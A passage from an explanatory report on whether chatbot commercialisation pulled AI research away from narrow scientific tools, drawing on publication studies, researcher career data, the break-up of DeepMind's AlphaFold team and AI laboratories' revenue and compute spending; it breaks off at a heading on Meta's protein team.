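The difference comes mostly from how easily one technology replaces the other. Few people need both an electric car and a petrol car for the same journey, so when one gains, the other usually loses. Chatbots and narrow tools mostly do different jobs, so the car figures are a poor guide to AI as a whole. They may still apply in fields where a general model can replace a specialised one.

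A fuel tax also differs from the release of ChatGPT because it changes how profitable a clean engine is without changing the engineering. ChatGPT's release gave companies new information about demand and about the method at the same time. To imitate the car study, an economist could use AI companies' customer bases before November 2022 to measure their exposure to consumer demand, then test whether the most exposed companies shifted their research most. This would be harder than in the car study, which had more than 3,000 patent holders, because only a handful of laboratories train leading general models, and they have copied each other's methods since ChatGPT's release.

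When tastes change, companies sometimes respond by making their products more distinct. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, by Aghion, Benabou and colleagues, models carmakers whose customers care about the environment. In their model, a carmaker in close competition has a reason to develop a greener car, because it sets the company apart from its rivals. An AI company might likewise turn to scientific tools to distinguish itself from companies with similar chatbots, if enough buyers would pay for the tools.

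General models and narrow tools share methods, which may weaken the influence of past work in AI. The car equation also suggests a way to test this. It has separate terms for the effects of a company's clean and dirty knowledge on its later clean research. A similar test for AI would compare how much a laboratory's earlier work on general models and its earlier work on scientific tools each help it produce new scientific tools. If the two effects were about equal, years spent on chatbots would do little to keep the laboratory from moving into scientific tools.

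All of this requires a way to measure research, and patents are a worse measure in AI than in the car industry. Aghion and colleagues could rely on them because carmakers regard patents as good protection against imitation. In a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, cars ranked among the top three industries for how well patents protect inventions. AI companies often keep a training method secret or publish it as a paper, and they can give away a model without patenting it. A patent count would also miss the computing power that a laboratory moves between projects, which may be its scarcest resource.

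## Evidence from AI publications and researchers' careers

Much AI research is never patented, so economists and computer scientists have turned to papers and employment records. Dates matter because anything that happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot be a response to it.

### Topics before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. Their data end in August 2020. To find out what the papers were about, they used a topic model, which sorts papers by vocabulary. It finds groups of words that often occur in the same abstracts, such as "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and treats each group as a topic. A paper can then be 60% about medical care and 40% about image recognition. Klinger and colleagues ended up with more than 550 topics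 and measured the diversity of AI research in three ways:

- *Balance* is how evenly papers spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares. Four equal topics score 0.25, while one topic with 70% of the papers and three with 10% each score 0.52, which means more concentration.
- *Rao-Stirling diversity* also takes account of how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper, and adds up the results. A field split between protein structures and film recommendations scores higher than one split between film and music recommendations.
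- *Weitzman diversity* uses the distances and ignores the shares. A neglected topic counts as much as a popular one, provided somebody still works on it.

On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as neural networks spread to new uses, and stopped rising in 2017. On the third, it mostly levelled off earlier. Other topic models and other definitions of AI gave broadly similar results, though diversity declined in some cases. But 60% of the papers dated from after 2018, and in a field growing that fast, the number of papers on nearly every topic could rise while diversity stayed flat.

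Companies' papers were less diverse than the rest on every measure. The difference is less clear when organisations are compared individually. Many of the estimates for individual organisations are too imprecise to establish a difference, and MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which all work closely with companies, were among the least diverse, along with Google and Microsoft.

Companies wrote relatively more than universities about advertising, recommendations and the efficient use of graphics chips, and relatively less about medical scans, patient care and epidemics. This fits the view that commercial demand draws research away from science, but the demand came from search engines and online shops, as there was no chatbot market yet. Company papers also received about twice as many citations, even after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, so companies may have influenced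 the field out of proportion to their number of papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers with Big Tech funding.

A much larger study also finds a change in 2017. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally papers use keywords. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 as a few become dominant. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over eight years, while AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

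Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so the timing favours technical success as the explanation for at least the start of the shift. It doesn't rule out commerce, since transformers were useful for products from the beginning. Lu and colleagues report a similar cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, which suggests that a successful narrow tool can concentrate attention too.

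They also followed 3.7 million authors and found that 53.8% of moves between AI, computer systems and theory ended in AI. The other 46.2% includes all moves out of AI. AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year they studied, so it was attracting researchers decades before chatbots.

### What grew after 2022

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, papers on "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. All five conferences grew quickly, however, and subtracting the language-model papers from the totals shows what happened to everything else:

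| Papers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, "large language models" | 5 | 447 |
| ACL, all others | 1,646 | 4,100 |
| Five conferences, any "language model" keyword | Under 340 | 3,720 |
| Five conferences, all others | About 8,400 | 16,080 |

The number of papers on other work roughly doubled, though their share fell. Since the five conferences together grew by a factor of almost 2.3, a topic lost papers only if its share fell by more than 56%. Some topics' shares probably did fall that much. Machine translation peaked at 64 ACL papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference nearly tripled in size.

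The jump from 5 to 447 also exaggerates the change, because part of it comes from new vocabulary. Researchers worked on language models well before most of them used the word "large". The broader keyword count grew roughly elevenfold, compared with almost ninetyfold for the narrower label at ACL.

The surge came right after ChatGPT's release, but papers on diffusion models, a method for generating images and other data, increased about as abruptly, from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Research on a new method can evidently grow this quickly without a popular chatbot, although image generators also had paying customers.

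Counts from a single conference such as ACL can also mislead because a subject can shrink there when its researchers start publishing elsewhere. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language researchers. The share of their papers that appeared at ACL and related venues held at just under 80% until 2020 and fell to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Jurgens attributes this more to changing conventions about where to publish than to changing topics.

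The balance between companies and universities in published AI research hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, though one might expect companies' share to grow if commercial competition had taken over the field after 2022. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tested this with arXiv's AI preprints, which increased from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. They could not identify affiliations for about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of these by hand for each year and divided up the rest in the same proportions. By these rough estimates, companies working alone wrote 9.0% of the preprints in 2021 and 8.7% in 2025, while the share written jointly by companies and universities went from 26.6% to 27.6%.

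The mix of subjects changed more, but not dramatically. Papers filed mainly under language rose from 13% to 15% of the total, and computer vision stayed at about 15%. General machine learning fell from 28% to 22%, even though its number of papers nearly tripled. These categories are too broad to show what people were building, since a paper on protein structures and one on chatbots can both count as machine learning.

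None of these studies counts narrow scientific tools separately, so they can't establish whether research shifted away from them. Counting only AI conference papers would also miss some of these tools. AlphaFold's developers, for example, published its main results in the journal *Nature*.

### One field in detail

Software engineering has a better record. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, classified all 4,790 research papers at its three main conferences from 2018 to 2026, whether or not they involved AI. AI papers rose from 13% of the total in 2018 to 55% in 2025. The table compares average yearly output in 2018–2022 with 2023–2025:

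| Conference | Change in AI papers per year | Change in other papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | +107.5 | +35.3 |
| ICSE | +68.5 | +17.7 |
| FSE | +31.2 | −37.6 |
| All three | +207.1 | +15.4 |

Two of the conferences expanded and accepted more papers of both kinds, which counts against simple displacement. At FSE, other work shrank by more than AI work grew. Despite the overall increase of 15.4, non-AI papers declined in 12 of 21 research areas, including software design and program repair. Saghi and colleagues note that they have data only on accepted papers, not submissions, so they can't tell whether AI papers pushed the others out. The results for research areas are also less reliable than those for conferences, because a language model did most of the sorting by area and agreed with human coders only 67% to 82% of the time.

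The clearest displacement happened within AI. Until 2022, most of the growth came from neural networks other than large language models, which researchers often trained for a single job such as finding faults in code. Papers using these networks then became less common, and by 2025 only about 87 of the 421 AI papers used anything other than a large language model. But 93% of the AI papers since 2023 addressed problems the field was already studying, so researchers mostly changed their tools rather than their problems. The number of specialised systems therefore fell, although the amount of work on software faults did not.

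This is to be expected where general models are good substitutes for narrow ones, but software engineering suits general models unusually well because programs are text, which language models handle well. A field that depends on laboratory measurements may not follow the same path.

### Who leaves the universities

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson warned in *Science* that industry was coming to dominate AI research. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists their evidence as 115,234 papers by 220,232 authors. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that companies produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) uses the same index to track where new AI PhDs went to work. In 2011, 40.9% went into industry and 41.6%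 into academia. In 2022, the figures were 70.7% and 20%. Most of the class of 2022 would have chosen their jobs before ChatGPT came out.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked papers to US Census employment records to track the jobs and earnings of about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The records cover researchers even after they stop publishing. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of university AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

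Young researchers are the most likely to leave universities. Among those under 40, the share leaving each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. The increase after 2017 came from moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, while moves to smaller or younger firms stayed level. Researchers under 30 went mostly into professional and technical services or the information sector. Those over 45 were much less likely to join the information sector and tended to go into health care instead, so not everyone who leaves a university gives up science for consumer products.

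The pay gap between industry and universities is widest among the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000. The typical gain from moving to industry is smaller. AI researchers who left for industry ended up earning 63% more than comparable researchers who moved between universities, whereas the premium for scientists in general was 23%.

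In the economic model, scientists go where they earn more, and these figures suggest that companies were competing hard on pay for AI skills. But top pay began rising sharply in the early 2010s, after neural networks made rapid progress in recognising images. The data stop a year before ChatGPT, so they describe the labour market that chatbot companies entered and can't measure those companies' effect on it.

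### What people publish after moving

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had moved between universities, and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They did not test whether the researchers changed topics.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched 150,000 computer scientists with their online career profiles and compared those who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, the company group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the university group's, and its output in other areas of computer science had fallen by about 65%.

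With those reductions, a researcher who would have written ten papers on AI and ten on other subjects writes 5.4 and 3.5, so AI rises from 50% to 61% of her published work although she publishes less of both. Within AI, publications fell least in language research and most in computer vision and at a group of general AI conferences. Researchers at the companies also became more likely to write highly cited AI papers and less likely to write highly cited papers on anything else.

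Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas because of these moves. They warn that the estimate is too high if researchers publish unusually fast just before a move in order to get hired, and too low if those researchers would have become even more productive without the move.

These results support the idea that a company job narrows what a researcher publishes. However, the study compares AI with the rest of computer science, and AlphaFold and ChatGPT both count as AI. It also puts computational biology in a broad group with cybersecurity and economics. The study requires five years of data after each move, and the data end in 2023, so every researcher in it had moved by 2018.

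### What publication data leave out

Researchers publish fewer papers after moving to companies, which makes paper counts an unreliable measure of what they work on. A university researcher who builds protein models may join a company and keep building them without publishing, or she may start work on a chatbot. In either case, she stops publishing on proteins. Paper counts will therefore overstate the decline in work on scientific tools if companies keep that work private.

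Companies also keep work on general models secret. By Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures, roughly 36% of AI preprints in 2025 had company authors, whereas companies produced 90% of notable models in 2024. If laboratories publish little about the systems that earn them the most money, research has moved further towards general models than the papers show. It is hard to know whether more work goes unpublished on general models or on narrow scientific tools.

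The labels researchers give their work can also be misleading. A team that once described its work as drug discovery may now call it an agent for drug discovery, because the new term attracts reviewers and funders. A topic model would record a change of direction even if the work were the same. It would miss a real change when a laboratory replaces a specialised network with a general model but keeps the old label.

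Since 2022, researchers have also used chatbots to write papers. Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that language models helped prepare more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. If chatbots speed up writing, the number of papers on scientific tools can rise while the number of people building those tools stays the same. This weakens the most reassuring finding so far, that other kinds of research kept growing alongside research on language models.

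The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Drug researchers could compare diseases that a policy affected with diseases that it didn't. But ChatGPT reached every AI laboratory in the same week, and biologists and climate scientists heard about it at the same time, so there is no similar group of researchers who never learned about it.

### A better comparison

One way around this is to compare people who heard the same news but received different job offers. Miserocchi and colleagues have already done most of the work needed for this comparison. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected submissions and reviewers' scores public. Many papers fall close to the acceptance threshold, where the decision is partly luck. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared authors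 whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years.

An economist could repeat this with authors who were building narrow scientific tools when they submitted, and check three years later whether they still were. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

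| Still building scientific tools after three years | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted in 2017–2019 | 70% | 74% |
| Submitted in 2022–2023 | 55% | 69% |

The rejected group fell by 5 points between the two periods. Excitement about language models could explain that drop, because it would affect both groups. The accepted group fell by 15 points, and the extra 10 would suggest that recruitment also had an effect. To link that effect to chatbots, the economist would then check whether the recruiting companies sold chatbots or mainly sold software to other businesses.

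The study would need payroll records, public code and released models, because papers alone would miss work inside companies. It would also have to combine several conferences, since few ICLR authors build scientific tools, though few conferences publish their rejections. Acceptance might also keep a toolmaker in science by leading to a secure post. Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance helped women get tenure-track posts, but found no such effect for men.

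Even a clear result would apply only to individual researchers. If a university replaces a departing researcher who builds scientific tools with someone equally good, the field loses nothing. The economist would therefore also have to track whether the laboratories people left filled the vacancies and kept releasing tools.

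## What happened at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a natural test of the critics' claim because it built AlphaFold and now builds the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot. Papers and employment records reveal little about companies' private decisions, but reporters and departing staff have made some of DeepMind's public.

### From grand challenges to Gemini

For years, managers at DeepMind picked hard scientific problems with concrete goals and gave each one a dedicated team. Protein folding suited this approach because the field had a blind test, CASP, in which researchers predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded the test, says in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that DeepMind wanted a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether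 it had succeeded. AlphaFold 2 dominated the test in 2020.

DeepMind had no outside customers. Its revenue, more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024, came from other parts of Google, so its projects depended on what Google's managers wanted.

Google's priorities changed at the end of 2022. It already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, recalls that Noam Shazeer, who helped build LaMDA in 2021, left in frustration because Google was slow to turn it into a product. Google may have had a financial reason to delay. It earns much of its money from search advertisements, and Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red", and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and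 Alphabet, upended the work of numerous groups to respond.

This order of events favours a commercial explanation over a technical one. Google's researchers knew in 2021 that a language model could hold a conversation, but the company reorganised only after a rival had won over the public. Google was also protecting a market it already had, whereas in the economic model researchers move towards a larger one.

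In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. Pichai announced in *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis) that Hassabis would lead work on general AI systems that would "help power the next generation of our products and services". The first big project was a series of models that could handle images and other data as well as text. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution", though he has since said that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. A vice-president for products joined his leadership team.

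Neither man announced any cuts to science. Google Research, a separate division, kept its work on health, climate and quantum computing, so DeepMind's history covers only part of what happened to science at Google. DeepMind continued work on AlphaFold after the merger, and in 2024 it released a third version that predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs.

Gemini grew much faster, however. In 2024, Google consolidated more teams to speed up work on its models, as *Building for our AI future* explains. By August 2026, the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis was describing DeepMind as "the AI engine room of Google". Kahn, who has covered the laboratory for years, wrote in June 2026 that there was a sense that science had become less of a priority than just before ChatGPT, although a large team still worked on it. This impression is well informed,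 but nobody outside Google has the staff numbers or computing budgets to check it.

### Chat first, coding later

Competition over chatbots may have delayed Google's work on agents, though critics often assume that such competition leads directly to them. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer says the company's mistakes began in the summer of 2025. Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and it failed to prioritize coding while its rivals moved ahead in coding and agents. The two go together because writing software takes many steps, and an agent can run a program to check whether it works.

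Google did well at chat. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and this time OpenAI declared a code red. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in his memo to staff that ChatGPT still needed major improvements (Goldman, 2025). But Google soon fell behind again. It promised its next leading model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026 and hadn't released it by early August. Three engineers told Nolan that the model was late because Google had neglected coding.

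By April 2026, Google had set up a special team to improve Gemini's coding, partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better, as The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports. Google's finance chief said AI helped write about half of the company's code, while Anthropic claimed nearly 100%, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff they "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution".

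On this account, consumer chat held back agents at one company, and competition over programming tools then drove their development. Both pressures were commercial, but only the first came from consumer chatbots, and its effect was the opposite of what critics expect. The two markets have since begun to merge. Nolan gives the example of Anthropic's Cowork, which uses the technology behind its programming tool Claude Code to organise files and draft documents for people who don't write code.

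Brin also had a motive that doesn't depend on customers. He told staff that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself, because coding agents could eventually do much of the work of AI researchers. Google trains some models on its internal code and cannot release them to the public, but it can use them to develop its next models faster. (Faster development also helps Google compete, so this motive is not entirely separate from commerce.)

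The evidence for the delay is fairly weak. Only one engineer made the specific claim about chat and search, anonymously and with hindsight, and engineers on a late project have a reason to blame other people's priorities. Google accepted that it needed to improve in coding and agents, but said its teams were working on it. Competing in chatbots had also given Google a strong general-purpose model, which any agent needs. Without the code red of 2022, Google might have been even further behind. The engineer's account also doesn't concern scientific tools, since Google was choosing between two uses of the same kind of model.

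### The AlphaFold team breaks up

On 29 July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* says the newspaper based its report on an analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter. DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, and it confirmed the moves. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, some researchers moved to projects built around Gemini and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, while others joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at Google DeepMind had left the company.

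The yearly rate this share implies depends on the period. If a quarter of the authors left over the five years since DeepMind published its main AlphaFold paper in 2021, the loss is between 5% and 6% a year. If those departures all came in the two years after the 2024 paper, it is about 13%. Neither rate would be extraordinary at a technology company, though Kahn remembers a time when DeepMind boasted that nobody ever left.

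How many of the reassigned authors went to each destination matters more, and neither Google nor the press has published those numbers. Science lost a great deal if most of them now improve Gemini for office workers, but it may have lost nothing if most of them design enzymes.

The timing is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* placed the moves in the previous year, but a DeepMind spokesperson told *Scientific American* that many had happened more than a year earlier. If so, those moves came before Google set up its coding team and cannot have been a response to that crisis. They still came well after ChatGPT and the merger, so chatbots could still have been a cause.

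Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind was now also building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually to automate parts of their research. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* describes the laboratory as building these systems "instead of one team per problem". But fusion and enzyme design are still bounded scientific problems, so Kohli seems to have described an addition to the old strategy as much as a replacement. DeepMind attributed the moves to its evolving scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

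John Jumper took charge of the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his PhD, according to his farewell message, quoted in The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis and continued to study how proteins bind to one another and to potential drugs. Early in 2026, he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined "Code Strike", Google's team for catching up in coding. In June, Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on the AlphaFold team, went there too.

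### New leaders in August 2026

A week after the *Financial Times* story, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, he told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" and would do more at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory, including Gemini's development and the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu described his main focus as a clear path to "our ambitious Gemini roadmap".

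Some outsiders saw this as a defeat for long-term research. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, argued that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other directions, such as world models, which learn to simulate how an environment behaves. But Shipper was only guessing at Hassabis's reasons. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan also said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The announcement probably confirmed a gradual shift of power more than it caused one.

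Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day, although Google said the two moves were unconnected. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean thinks a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interests.

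Dean's comment suggests that Google's duty to its shareholders limited what he could do there. However, Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so Google is still helping to pay for work it no longer runs. Discovery Loop aims to automate research across all of science, which is a much more general goal than AlphaFold's, so it is not a return to that approach.

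### Four explanations

People have explained the break-up of the AlphaFold team in at least four ways, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the authors should go | What should happen to DeepMind's other science |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Gemini products, above all where Google is behind | Projects that earn little lose people, finished or not |
| A finished task | The next scientific problems | Unfinished projects keep their people or gain some |
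| A judgement that general models do science better | Gemini systems for scientists | New projects start from a general model |
| Poaching by rivals | Other companies | Projects lose people whom Google tried to keep |

Biologists outside the company mostly favour the second explanation. Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind's decision was "not surprising", because DeepMind had succeeded by its own measure. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the work that AlphaFold built on, would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" DeepMind's continuing work on enzymes, genomics and fusion supports their view. The fusion work is especially good evidence, because a company that cared only about the next few years' revenue would be unlikely to assign people to it.

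But AlphaFold finished only a benchmark, and much of structural biology remains unsolved. Many proteins change shape as they work or belong to larger molecular machines, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes and how molecules will bind. Moult spoke of "a whole string of these problems", and DeepMind could have assigned the same team to one of them. Isomorphic Labs is pursuing some of them, but to develop its own drugs. Finishing one task also can't explain why Kohli's strategy changed, because a laboratory that believed in grand challenges would have chosen another.

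Kohli's reason, that general models can now help with many kinds of science, fits the change of strategy better. DeepMind has already built a Gemini-powered "AI scientist" to help researchers in different fields. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, says Jumper was also interested in using large language models for science, and doubts that he would have left without a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. If Kahn is right, a creator of the most famous narrow scientific tool chose to pursue science at a company built on general models. But Jumper has not given his reasons. Kohli also has an interest in the matter, because he works for a company that sells Gemini, and scientists there may find it easier to get money and chips for projects that use it.

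Commercial pressure best explains Code Strike. Two leading protein researchers joined the team, which was meant to catch up with rivals in programming and seems to have little to do with structural biology. It is unclear whether Google asked them to move or they volunteered. Scientific American also reports friction inside Google over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, which earned prestige but little direct revenue. This is another example of the appropriability problem, although Google was willing to accept it for years.

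Poaching can explain only some of the departures, since most of the authors stayed at Google. Staff told Nolan that rivals made aggressive offers and that engineers were rushing to join labs before they went public. Google responded with large retention bonuses. Staff also mentioned frustration at being behind and burnout from 60-hour weeks. Google also lost people outside science. Shazeer, whom Google had rehired in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, was co-leading Gemini when he left for OpenAI in the same week that Jumper announced his move. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, a reason unrelated to science or chatbots.

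These explanations overlap. Rivals could make large offers because investors expected general models to be profitable, so poaching was partly commercial pressure. A manager may also sincerely believe that Gemini is the best way to do science, and find it easier to act on that belief because Gemini makes money. The best explanation for closing AlphaFold itself seems to be that it had finished its task, and the best explanation for Jumper's next job seems to be competition over coding. The change in strategy is much harder to attribute to a single cause.

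### What one laboratory can establish

DeepMind's history shows that a successful scientific laboratory can come under commercial pressure and respond to it. Google reorganised its research after ChatGPT was released, although it had possessed similar technology for more than a year. The new organisation's first big project was to build general models for products, and three years later a Nobel laureate in chemistry was working on software for programmers.

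It is unclear how much science was lost, because no one can observe what DeepMind would have done without ChatGPT. It might have kept a protein team, or it might have closed the team once AlphaFold 3 was finished and moved to general models anyway, since general AI had been its aim from the start. DeepMind is also an unusual company, and critics discuss it because it had a famous scientific project to lose. A laboratory that had kept its scientists would attract much less attention.

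Google could answer part of the question from its own records by comparing AlphaFold's authors with people who were working on unfinished problems, such as fusion, in the same year. If 80% of the AlphaFold authors but only 30% of the fusion researchers had changed projects by 2026, the completion of AlphaFold's task would explain much of the difference. If 75% of the fusion researchers had also moved, there must have been a broader cause, and their destinations would help identify it. Moves to general products would suggest commercial pressure, while moves to Gemini systems for scientists would fit Kohli's account. Google would also need to count each team's chips, because a team can keep all its members and still lose the computing power to train anything.

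Even a complete record of this kind would cover only Google's contribution to science. In 2024, DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academic researchers use the trained model. Independent groups have since built their own versions. Moult therefore doubts the break-up will have much effect on protein research. The greater risk is to work on the problems DeepMind would otherwise have taken on next, because outside researchers have no finished system to copy.

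## Where other laboratories, investors and governments put their money

Google could pay for AlphaFold out of advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund such work, so they depend on investors and sales of their own products.

### Which products pay

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said that consumers and businesses now contribute half each (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Business revenue had doubled in three months, while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. These figures imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses supplied three quarters of the growth. Friar credited products for coding and cybersecurity, and companies starting to use OpenAI's agents.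 Two years earlier, she had said that paying consumers brought in about three quarters of all revenue.

Anthropic took in more, $16.8 billion in the same quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two totals aren't directly comparable. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If the partners kept 20% of that half, Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method would be about $15 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

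Anthropic's revenue is harder to divide between consumers and businesses, because it comes from subscriptions and metered use, and both groups can buy either. But large companies are clearly very important. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts 11,900 customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who don't write code average under $75 a month, so coding seems to account for much of the heavy spending. PitchBook (2026) put revenue from Claude Code at $2.5 billion a year, but that estimate dates from the second quarter and is probably far too low by now.

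Agents for businesses therefore give both companies a stronger incentive than consumer chat does. This weakens the claim that consumer chatbots are steering research today. It is weaker evidence about 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's revenue came mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and the company was building the models that its agents now run on.

### What the chips are doing

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with roughly $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and training. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, abandoned attempts and future models.

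Serving customers therefore hadn't displaced research at OpenAI, at least in 2024. But almost all of that research was on general-purpose models. A protein project at such a company competes for chips with both paying customers and the development of the next model, and it would still compete with the next model if every customer left.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. In principle, that leaves more room for projects that earn nothing. But Mowshowitz, reading the filing, thinks the core of Anthropic's plan is to automate AI research, which the company believes it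 must do to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, any spare chips would be of obvious use for that work.

### Meta's protein team

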